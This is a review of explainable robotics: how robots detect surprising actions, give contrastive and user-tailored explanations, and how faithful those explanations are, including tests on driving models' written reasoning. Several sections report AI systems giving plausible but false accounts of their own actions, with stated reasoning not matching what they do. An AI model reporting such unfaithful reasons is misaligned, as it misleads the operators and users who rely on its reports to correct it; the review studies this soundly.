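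This simple model of surprise would be easy to add to a BDI robot, but it fails in some important cases because it stores pairs of actions without the reasons for them. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot stops and turns back because of a bed in the corridor. It explains why, and adds "turn back" to the actions expected after "stop". A week later it stops and turns back because its battery is low. The pair is now familiar, so the robot gives no explanation, and the nurse assumes that the medicines will be a few minutes late when they will actually take more than an hour. Storing the reason with each pair of actions would fix this fault.

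The algorithm also does not flag expected actions that go wrong. If the robot reaches for a cup and drops it, the algorithm does not trigger an explanation, because reaching was the expected action. It also does not flag a robot standing still, because there is no next action to compare. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues' participants wanted explanations for errors and inability, among other situations, so a robot would need a separate failure detector to cover these two.

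When the robot commits to a plan, it runs the test on the whole plan and immediately marks the surprising actions as learned. If it then abandons the plan, it will treat the user as having learned actions that never happened. As printed, the algorithm also compares only neighbouring steps within one plan, so it never tests a plan's first step. Going to the dishwasher seems to be such a step. In the accompanying diagram, the robot compares each action with its last one, so it would test the first step too. Wang and colleagues presumably intended this. They ran the algorithms in a simulated household but didn't test the resulting explanations on users.

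### Choosing the relevant conditions

The same questionnaire asked which kind of explanation would be useful, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
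| The unexpected action alone | 1.53 |

The key contextual factors are the few beliefs or conditions that led to the odd action. Participants preferred an explanation that gave only these factors to a longer one, though the differences among the top three explanations are modest and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for them. Participants preferred all three by a much wider margin to an explanation that gave only the goal. This makes sense because the user in the dishwasher example gave the order, so "I am putting the cups away" tells them nothing new.

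The second algorithm tries to find the key factors automatically. Starting from the surprising action, it does the following:

1. It collects the context conditions of the plans that led to the action, from the smaller plan up to the one that the user's order triggered.
2. It goes through the remaining steps of the current plan until it finds one that would change any of these conditions.
3. It returns the conditions, together with the steps up to and including that one.

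For the dishwasher, the collected conditions include "the door is closed". Going to the dishwasher doesn't change that, but opening the door does. The algorithm therefore returns the closed door and the two steps, and the robot can say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going over to open it." (The printed formula collects conditions only from the plans above the current one, which would leave out the closed door if that condition belongs to the smaller plan. The worked example makes clear that it should be there.)

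This is a good answer to "What are you doing over there?", but it doesn't really answer the user's likely question, which is why the robot didn't get the cups first. It could have collected them on its way and opened the door when it arrived. The missing fact, which appears in one of the questionnaire's sample explanations, is that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding things. The algorithm doesn't look for facts like this, because they limit what an action can do and aren't conditions for choosing a plan. If a programmer simply wrote the steps in a sensible order, the robot may have no record of why.

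### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why did you do this rather than that?" Philosophers call the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil out of their question, and the explainer may then assume the wrong one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells how the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

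Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three planning problems and collected 168 questions about the plans. All but 11 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive. The share of "why" questions was far higher than in the household videos, probably because the participants already knew the rules of each problem and could see the whole plan, so they had few facts left to ask about. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action "rather than not being used". Some of these participants may have asked only why the robot did something, with the researchers adding the foil.

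Their system answers contrastive questions using the robot's planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. It turns the alternative implied by the question into a constraint, adds this to the planning problem, runs the same planner again and shows the original and new plans side by side. If the user asks why an action is missing, the system adds a new goal that only this action can achieve, so every valid plan has to include it. If the user asks why an action is there, the system makes any plan containing it invalid.

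Their example is a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. Robots must prepare a shelf before unloading onto it, and they can't prepare one while carrying a pallet. The original plan takes 20.003 time units.

| The user's question | What the planner must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load the second pallet? | Have Tom load it at some point | 23.502 |
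| Why does Tom prepare shelf 6, rather than load the second pallet? | Have Tom load it at that moment | The robots can't finish |
| Why does Tom drive on from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | Leave that move out | 23.502 |
| Why doesn't Tom prepare shelf 4? | Have Tom prepare it | 23.004 |

Tom drives to shelf 2 after preparing the shelves to get out of Jerry's way. The move looks pointless, but without it the job takes about 3.5 units longer. The two questions about loading the pallet have very different answers. Tom can load it later, which takes more time, but loading it straight away would leave both robots holding loads with no shelf ready to put them on. A robot that misunderstood which question the user was asking would give a misleading answer.

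The dishwasher example is similar. If the planner had to send the robot to the table first, the robot would reach the closed dishwasher with its hands full and have to put the cups down, open the door and pick them up again. The robot could say, "If I fetched the cups first, I would have to put them down to open the door," which is short and answers the user's question. To work this out, a BDI agent that only chooses from a library of ready-made plans would also need a planner and a description of what each action requires.

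This approach also has drawbacks. In tests on 840 automatically generated questions, the planner failed to find an alternative plan in time for 86 of them, although it had three minutes for most problems and six for one. Few people would wait that long for an explanation. A failed search also doesn't show that no plan exists, because the planner may have missed one. When the planner does find a plan, it may include the user's action without using it. In the last row of the table, Tom prepares shelf 4 but nobody puts anything on it. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to the goal, the plan took 29.003 units and still included unnecessarily putting a pallet down on shelf 4 and picking it up again.

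The user's alternative is sometimes better than the robot's plan, because planners often settle for a plan that is good enough. One of the automatically generated questions led to a plan with a cost 84.83 lower than the original's, which was about 256. In such cases the robot has to tell the user honestly that it has no good reason for what it did, which is useful for the user to know.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) classes this method as counterfactual reasoning, the top rung of a "ladder of causation" that runs from seeing to doing to imagining. But the robot can only assess alternatives using its own model, so if its map has the wrong travel time for a corridor, it will compare the two routes wrongly and may defend the slower one.

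A comparison of plans also leaves the user to work out the reason for the difference. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, 20 people used the system to question the warehouse plan. The ten who saw the differences highlighted and the costs displayed were more satisfied than the ten who saw the plans without these aids. Both groups got the alternative plan, so the result is better evidence for the display than for contrastive explanation itself. Some participants still wanted the robot to explain the rules or logic behind an action, and others would have liked a sentence or a picture. A 2026 trial compared contrastive explanations with full ones.

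### Supplying only what the user is missing

The rule that a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet explains Tom's behaviour. Users who already know this rule may need no explanation, and others may need only to be told it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds its method on this idea. It represents the robot's and the user's views of the task as two models of the same kind. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, what it changes and how much time or other resources it uses. The robot's plan uses the fewest resources according to its own model, but it puzzles the user if another plan seems to use fewer according to theirs.

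The robot then uses model reconciliation to find the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. The search starts with the user's model and changes one fact at a time, checking after each change whether the robot's plan has become the best available. Every correction has to come from the robot's own model, so the method can't persuade the user with a claim which that model contradicts.

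Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate it with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and can't see why it tucks its arm in between. The user's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- Driving requires a tucked arm.
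- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The first fact is enough to explain the robot's plan, because once the user knows it, the plan looks like the shortest that works. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because they still think that lowering the torso is a separate step. Telling them at the start that tucking the arm also lowers the torso would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more facts about the robot can't undo it, and recognise that such explanations need more detail. The first fact would probably be enough for a visitor, but a nurse who works with the robot every day would be better off with the longer explanation.

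In the kitchen, the method would give people different explanations depending on what they need to know. It would tell someone who thinks the dishwasher is open that it is closed, and someone who can see the closed door that the robot can't open it with its hands full. Wang and colleagues' algorithm would mention the closed door to both.

It is hard for a robot to know what its user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the user's model, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Neither is likely on a hospital ward, where the researchers discovered the staff's mistaken beliefs about the patrol robot only by questioning them. Krarup and colleagues instead use the user's questions to identify what is bothering them, but this works only if people ask. A robot could combine the two approaches by starting with a guess about what a typical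 nurse knows and correcting it when a nurse asks something.

Even with a perfect model of the user, there may be several equally short explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value these theoretically equivalent explanations differently. People also don't always aim for the shortest explanation themselves. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, asked 22 students to explain a robot's routes through a damaged building by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Students who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly marked the minimum. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, so marking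 everything took little effort. The experiment suggests that brevity is useful when communication takes time or effort, but that people don't want it for its own sake.

Sometimes the robot can avoid explaining by doing what the user expects, which Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable behaviour. This can be a sensible choice when the expected plan is only slightly worse than the robot's own, but not when the robot can't carry out the expected plan, as when a user expects Fetch to drive with its arm out.

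### What to say first

If a robot does have to describe a whole plan, it might seem natural to start with the first step. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, argue for starting with the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from others the listener thinks possible. Suppose there are four possible plans, all equally likely. A step that appears in all four leaves the chance of picking the right one at a quarter. If it appears in two, the chance rises to a half, and if it appears only in the robot's actual plan, the listener knows the answer. (This assumes that each plan containing a step is equally likely to lead the robot to mention it.)

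They tested this with 10 people and 12 scenarios in a simulated warehouse. In each scenario, a robot planned to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read its plan one line at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options. When one plan was told from the beginning, the robot first said it would go to the central corridor and then to the warehouse doors, which fit almost any goal. In the informative order, it first named the red circle and the blue cube it would pick up, then the exit.

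After a fifth of the plan, or about two lines, participants who read the informative order chose the right goal 85 per cent of the time. They needed half the plan to reach that level when they read it backwards, and nearly all of it when they read it forwards. The sample is tiny, and the robot wasn't allowed simply to state its goal, which it could have done by saying "I am collecting a red circle and a blue cube and leaving by the bottom door". The method is more useful when a robot can list its actions but has no ready-made sentence for its goal.

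This seems to conflict with the questionnaire, in which explanations giving only the goal scored 1.59 out of 5. But the kitchen user had given the robot its goal, while the warehouse participants were playing an operator who meets a robot without knowing what it is doing. Like the kitchen user, a nurse who ordered the medicines already knows the goal and needs the reason for the delay. A visitor who passes the robot in the corridor may want to know what it is for. Someone pushing a bed towards it mostly needs to know which way it will move next, so the first step of the plan is the right place to start.

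## Producing an explanation that matches the robot's actual reasons

A robot can give the nurse the right reason for an action only if its software can determine why it acted. Wang and colleagues' algorithms extract the reasons from the plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Many robots have no such plans, so a program that explains their behaviour has to infer or guess the reasons.

A guess about why a robot acted can be plausible but wrong. Suppose the delivery robot tells the nurse that it turned back because a bed was blocking the corridor. She will probably believe it, because hospital corridors are often full of beds. But the bed may have left plenty of room, and the robot may have turned back because its battery was low. Engineers can test whether the bed or the battery made it turn back.

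### Removing the stated cause

One test is to take away the stated cause and see whether the robot still does the same thing. Engineers could do this for the delivery robot in a simulator:

1. They load everything the robot had sensed and stored just before it stopped, and check that the simulated robot stops too.
2. They delete the bed and leave everything else alone.
3. They rerun the decision. If the robot now drives on, the bed was a cause of the stop.
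4. They repeat this for many stops and work out how often the action changed.

Suppose the engineers rerun 20 stops that the robot's explanation attributes to a bed, this time with the bed removed, and the robot drives on in 13 of them, a score of 65 per cent. (These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented.) With so few stops, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 per cent. The engineers should also rerun each stop several times with nothing removed, because a robot whose decisions vary from run to run will sometimes drive on anyway.

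The other seven explanations aren't necessarily false, because causes can overlap.

| Situation | Stops | Remove the bed | Remove the other cause | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bed alone blocks the way | 11 | Drives on | – | – |
| The bed and an open door together leave too little room | 2 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| The bed blocks the way, and so does a linen trolley behind it | 4 | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
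| The battery is low, and the bed leaves room to pass | 3 | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

In the four stops with a trolley, the bed was in the way, but the explanation fails the test because the trolley would have stopped the robot too. In the two stops with an open door, the explanation passes although it leaves out the door, which was half the reason. The bed mattered in 17 of the 20 stops, so only three explanations were simply wrong. Engineers can find these cases by removing causes in combination, but the number of reruns grows quickly. Ten possible causes have 1,023 combinations, and each needs its own rerun for every stop.

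### Robots with explicit plans

Faithful explanations are easiest to produce when the robot chooses its actions from a structure that people can read. The review by Marfil and colleagues lists several, including behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of conditions and actions. If the delivery robot's tree has a branch for blocked corridors that leads to the other lift, a program can record that the robot took this branch and turn the record into a sentence. Some planners store causal links, which connect a step to a later step that depends on it. The robot could use such a link to explain that it is calling the lift because it has to be on the third floor to reach the ward.

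This can still go wrong in at least two ways. First, the robot may hold a false belief. For example, a trolley in an open doorway may have made the patrol robot on the geriatric ward report a closed door. The explanation "I believe the door is closed" would then be faithful but mistaken. Second, something outside the plan may move or stop the robot. Many robots have a separate safety system that cuts power to the wheels when an object comes too close, and a program that reads only the plan won't find that reason.

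*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, an early system that answers "why" questions without using the robot's own software. Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte developed it as a chat interface for people who operate underwater vehicles. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's history and current status, works out the possible reasons and estimates the probability of each. It then fills in a sentence template and labels its confidence as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80 per cent) or low.

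In one sample conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is rising to its travelling depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. It can also answer "why not" questions. When asked why another vehicle isn't getting a GPS fix, it replies that the vehicle isn't allowed to on the way to its first point.

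The vehicle's control software presumably had one purpose when it started to climb, so the uncertainty came entirely from MIRIAM. If the expert had misunderstood the vehicle, MIRIAM would have repeated the mistake, possibly with high confidence. But the method works with any kind of control software, including neural networks that nobody can interpret. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also expected the explanations to suit operators because the expert was an operator. They hadn't yet tested this on users, though some users had remarked that words such as "likely" might make them less confident in the system.

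Later work at Heriot-Watt relied less on an expert's account. The thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* uses surrogates, which are simplified models of a robot's control software. Engineers can compare a surrogate's decisions with the robot's. This is an improvement, but the two may reach the same decision for different reasons. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues compare styles of explanation and train language models to give operators updates during a mission.

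### Robots with an explainer for each part

Most service robots combine separate modules for jobs such as planning, navigation and speech, and each module may store its reasons differently or not at all. HEXAR, which Love and colleagues published in January 2026, gives each module its own explainer. They tried it on TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, doing household tasks.

| Module | How its explainer works |
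|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, with repetitive lines removed, and a list of typical problems |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
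| Pizza recommendation | LIME, a standard method for explaining predictions, ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

HEXAR uses a selector to decide which explainer should answer. If a step in the latest plan failed, the selector picks the explainer for that step's module. If the plan itself was invalid, it picks the planner's explainer. Otherwise, it passes the user's question to a language model, which picks one. HEXAR attaches to the robot's existing logs and messages, so engineers don't have to change the software that controls the robot.

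Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two simpler systems. One gave all the logs and other data to a single language model. The other ran all five explainers on every question and had a language model merge their answers. The researchers created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a faulty plan. They ran each situation with three versions of the user's request and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per system.

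| | HEXAR | Single language model | All five explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the real cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the real cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The researchers then reversed the removal test by introducing a cause and checking whether the explanation included it. Running all five explainers found the cause almost as often as HEXAR, which chooses one, so the main benefit of choosing one was avoiding false statements. In one test, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger, and HEXAR reported that. The system with all five explainers reported it too, but incorrectly added that the robot's plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen, where the coffee was. A user who believed this might rewrite the request when they only needed to unplug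 the robot.

The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. Its one mistake came when the user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room, a trip the planner had left out. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which gave the unhelpful but accurate answer that it didn't have enough information.

HEXAR might do worse on a more complicated robot. Its selector assumes that the failed module is the one to explain, but a planner can send the robot to a room it can't enter. Navigation will then fail, and HEXAR will tell the user about a blocked route when the real fault was the planner's choice of room. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the modules in their test depended little on one another. Three of the researchers also marked the answers themselves, though they didn't know which system had produced each one and rarely disagreed. All the systems used Phi-4, a language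 model small enough to run on a home computer, and a stronger model might narrow the gap between them.

### Language models that read logs

The single language model in that comparison follows an approach from *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024). Robots already write long logs for engineers, so a program can search them for lines that seem relevant to a user's question and have a language model write an answer from those lines. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, needs no special explainers. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tried it on a navigation task from a European robotics competition and asked technical users to judge the explanations. Their ratings are mainly evidence that the explanations were plausible, since even an engineer can't tell from a well-written sentence whether it gives the right cause.

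Logs usually record events without the rules that connect them. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows an obstacle, then a battery reading of 19 per cent, then a cancelled route. A language model could write a convincing explanation that attributes the cancellation to either the obstacle or the battery. A stronger model may guess better, but it can't recover a reason that the software never recorded. The HEXAR results are consistent with this. The single model was competitive on navigation and planning, for which HEXAR's explainers also used language models. It did much worse on requests for help, where the causal model could identify which condition caused the request.

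The answers can also vary in quality. Scheltinga and Pek (2024), in *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, note that language models often can't explain robot logs well consistently, and try to improve them by retraining a small part of the model. Other researchers organise the evidence before the model reads it. Love and colleagues describe several of these systems:

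- REFLECT, from 2023, summarises the robot's plan, camera images and sound, and checks whether each part of the task succeeded. If one failed, it asks the language model what went wrong while the robot was acting. If none did, it asks what was wrong with the plan.
- RONAR turns the plan, images and positions of the robot's joints into a running narration, from which it can explain failures.
- RACCOON picks out the relevant modules and gives their information to one language model.

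Engineers can also have another program supply the facts and use the language model mainly for wording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models (2026)* takes the facts from an ontology, a formal description of things and the relations between them. In one version of Gebellí and colleagues' software for personalised explanations, one language model drafts an answer from the robot's data and a second adapts it to what the user already knows. Engineers can check the draft against the robot's records before the second model rewrites it, but they also have to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the facts.

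### Robots that write down their reasoning

None of this helps much with a robot controlled by a learned policy, a single neural network that turns camera images into movements. The network contains millions or billions of numbers, and none of them individually means "turn back if there is a bed".

Many recent vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, write text before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025)*, for example, breaks the job of sorting clothes into small steps, such as moving the gripper left, closer to the clothes, then turns each step into movement. Its developers report that this improves performance on long tasks and lets people inspect what the robot is about to do.

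The network could still have reached its decision in a different way from the one the text describes. *Do What You Say (2025)* uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a robot's written plan and what its actions achieve. It tries to close this gap by comparing the two while the robot runs.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by editing their reasoning. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", for instance, while leaving the camera images alone. The model then planned a path from the edited text, and they measured how far it had moved from the original path. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

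effect of the new meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

They judged the size of each effect by comparing it with the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. They also checked whether each model's unedited path went to the side stated in its text. The table shows results for three of the four models and leaves out ORION, which stated a direction too rarely to judge.

| Model and test scenes | Path went to the stated side | Effect of changing the meaning, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras |
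|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 1–8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's path usually matched its text, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Deleting the text had a larger effect, 19 to 26 per cent of that of blanking the cameras, so the path depends more on whether there is text than on what it means. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. A passenger could therefore use the text to predict the car's next move, but shouldn't treat it as the reason for the move.

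Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its text influenced its path more than AutoVLA's did, but the path went to the stated side less than half the time. The comparison may slightly understate how well Alpamayo's path matched its text, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended. Some of Alpamayo's statements are about small nudges around an obstacle, and on a bend, the curve of the road could shift the endpoint more than the nudge does.

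They also ran a removal test on three of the models by erasing the object that the reasoning had given as the cause. They discarded images where the erasure left traces, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. Once the object was gone, the models' text no longer mentioned it, so the text did depend on the image. The path didn't always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

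Researchers have run similar tests on robot arms. *When Reasoning Helps Action (2026)* reversed statements in a robot's reasoning, such as whether it was holding an object, and found no significant change in how often it completed its task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions (2026)* gives a robot an instruction and a piece of reasoning that name different objects, to test which of the two its success depends on. This matters for safety because an operator can correct a robot by rewriting its reasoning only if its actions depend on the content of that reasoning. The meaning of the text influenced some of the driving models much more than others, so developers have to test each model.

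The choice of test also matters, because cutting a robot's reasoning short can't show whether its actions depend on the meaning of the text or only on its presence. *Fast ECoT (2025)* measures faithfulness this way, by making a robot act after only some of its reasoning steps and seeing how much the action changes. But AutoVLA's path also changed when its text was removed, even though the meaning of the text hardly mattered. Changing the meaning of the text can separate the two effects. A model's skill at answering questions about causes isn't a good substitute for such a test. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu (2026) found no correlation across driving models between how well they answered such questions and how accurate their paths were.

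Developers can train a model so that its reasoning and actions agree. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its stated reason follows from the description, its chosen manoeuvre follows from the reason, and its path fits both the manoeuvre and the reason. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks and for driving like a human expert.

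On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of this model's outputs were consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained mainly for accurate paths. Its average path error was 4.32, against 4.17 for the other model. Foutter and colleagues reported a loss of accuracy of about 5 per cent, though the difference between these two figures is closer to 4 per cent. They also added dangers, such as a fallen cyclist, to 66 images and tested whether models responded properly. Their model gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6 per cent of cases, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. This is a difference of about two scenes, too few to show that training for consistency makes a car safer.

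Foutter and colleagues make clear that a model's stated reasons can be consistent with its path without being faithful. The model could choose its path directly from the images and then write reasons that fit it. Showing that the reasons caused the path requires changing them and checking whether the path changes too. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model has to turn right.

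### A car that decides through named concepts

Another approach is to rebuild part of the network so that its decisions must pass through named concepts. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net displays concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car drives.

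*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how CW-Net works. The car's original planner proposes several paths and represents each one, together with the scene, as a list of numbers, z. A final layer, R, scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car takes the highest-scoring path. CW-Net replaces R with two layers. The concept layer, C, turns z into probabilities for the named concepts, and a new scoring layer, R′, uses only those probabilities, so the score changes from R(z) to R′(C(z)). The researchers trained the new layers to recognise the concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

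In tests on a real car, CW-Net's display corrected some of the safety driver's guesses. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, which was evidence against the driver's explanation. They couldn't test CW-Net's explanation this way because there was no stopped vehicle to remove, but they could have set the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and rerun the decision. At another spot, the display gave nearby vehicles as the reason for a stop, and the car did start moving again after the driver moved it further from some parked cars.

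The most worrying case involved a cyclist. The car always stopped safely, but CW-Net's probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. Later analysis showed that the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and choosing paths that would have hit them, and that a separate safety system had stopped the car. A language model describing the scene would very likely have generated the explanation that the car stopped for the cyclist. This would have been plausible, and true of the car as a whole, but it would have hidden a dangerous fault in the planner. CW-Net's display exposed the fault by not showing the cyclist as a reason for stopping. It couldn't show what had stopped the car, because it covers only the planner.

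Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net changed the car's driving scores in simulation by less than 1 per cent. Its concept detection was much less reliable. In the 2024 version, average accuracy was 54 per cent and precision was 23 per cent, so fewer than a quarter of the concepts it detected were present. As with the phantom vehicle, an explanation can match the planner's actual reasons and still describe the road incorrectly.

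Leakage may explain how the planner can drive as well as before when it receives only such unreliable concepts. According to a March 2026 MIT News article, similar models sometimes use information other than the concepts they are supposed to rely on. In CW-Net, the scene is the same for every path the planner considers, so it can choose between them only if the concept probabilities differ from path to path. Some of that difference is legitimate, since one path may bring the car closer to a cyclist than another. But small differences could also carry information unrelated to cyclists, and the label on the display would then give only part of the reason. CW-Net also can't explain why it detected a concept, so the driver at the cone could learn that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle but not what had caused the error.

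### Interpretable controllers or explanations afterwards

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should make its decisions in a form people can read or whether explaining them afterwards is enough. Tomov (2026), one of CW-Net's developers at Motional, argues for the readable form in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. He points out that CW-Net's concepts directly determine how the car drives, while explanations in ordinary language may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

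The advantages of explaining afterwards are mostly practical. MIRIAM's developers didn't need to know how the vehicle's software worked, and HEXAR's developers could leave the robot's software unchanged. A hospital that already owns a delivery robot can't usually replace the robot's controller, but the supplier may be able to add an explainer. These explanations can also cover the whole robot, including a safety system that overrides the planner, if every part keeps a record.

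Interpretable controllers require extra work, mostly from developers. According to MIT News, the CW-Net team used 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. The car can only give reasons that someone included as concepts. Tomov acknowledges that adding explanations carelessly can make a system slower or worse at its job, though CW-Net largely avoided this. Reasoning in text also slows robots down. *ThinkingVLA (2026)* describes the delay as unavoidable for such models and suggests having the robot reason only when a step is complex or uncertain. That would save time, but it would leave no reasoning to consult when a step that seemed routine went wrong.

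Explaining a robot's actions afterwards is less work for developers, but users face the consequences when an explanation is wrong. In HEXAR's comparison, the single language model included something false in 28 per cent of its answers, and a nurse could not have told which ones. The supplier can reduce this risk by recording more and running removal tests, but that brings back much of the work, and it has to repeat the tests whenever the robot's software changes.

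A delivery robot can combine the two approaches. A neural network recognises the bed, which is hard to do with readable rules, while an explicit rule determines whether the robot waits or turns back. The robot records which condition applied, and a language model can then put the record into words. This leaves some uncertainty about why the network classified something as a bed, but the nurse rarely needs to know that. The approaches can't be combined this way if one network controls everything from camera to wheels. A hospital that buys such a robot should ask the supplier for removal-test results on the kinds of stop that matter on its wards, and treat the robot's stated reasons as guesses until it receives those results.

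## Choosing the form of an explanation for each user

A robot that has identified the correct reason for its behaviour still has to choose how to present it. Suppose a library robot brings a visitor her book late because a chair was blocking the aisle. It could explain this in one sentence, show her a map with the chair marked, or describe the whole trip. All three would be truthful, but she may strongly prefer one. Halilovic and colleagues (2024) propose a way for the robot to choose between them.

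### Explaining as a planned action

In this proposal, explaining is an action that the robot plans alongside moving and fetching. The same planner can therefore work out when to explain as well as how. It needs four things:

- States describe the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is and what kind of explanation the visitor prefers.
- Actions are what the robot can do, such as drive to a shelf, fetch a book or explain.
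- Transitions give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the robot's action.
- Rewards are scores for taking an action in a state. The robot earns them by finishing its task and by explaining in a way the visitor likes.

The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward.

The model covers four preferences: text or picture, rich or poor detail, long or short duration, and local or global scope. Halilovic and colleagues don't define scope, but researchers usually call an explanation local if it covers one decision and global if it covers the robot's overall behaviour.

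Halilovic and Krivic wrote their earlier model for planning explanations in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, 1998). It was deterministic, so every action had one certain outcome and the robot could not represent doubt about what a visitor wanted. The 2024 version uses RDDL (Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language), developed by Scott Sanner in 2010, which can attach probabilities to outcomes. For example, it can represent a 0.6 probability that the visitor prefers text, rather than treating that preference as certain. However, planning takes more computation because the planner has to consider many possible outcomes.

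### The library example

Halilovic and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot librarian and one visitor, whose preferences have these probabilities:

| Preference | Likelier option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Text, 0.6 | Picture, 0.4 |
| Detail | Poor, 0.7 | Rich, 0.3 |
| Duration | Long, 0.8 | Short, 0.2 |
| Scope | Global, 0.9 | Local, 0.1 |

There are 16 possible combinations of preferences. If the preferences are independent, the most likely combination is text with poor detail, long duration and global scope, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.30. A robot that always chose this combination would therefore get at least one preference wrong 70 per cent of the time.

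In the published plan, the robot drives to the book, picks it up and takes it to the visitor. Because it is late, it then explains itself using a picture with poor detail, long duration and global scope. This combination has a probability of 0.20, since text was more likely than a picture. The plan ends with the robot choosing rich detail after it has already given the explanation, so the choice has no effect.

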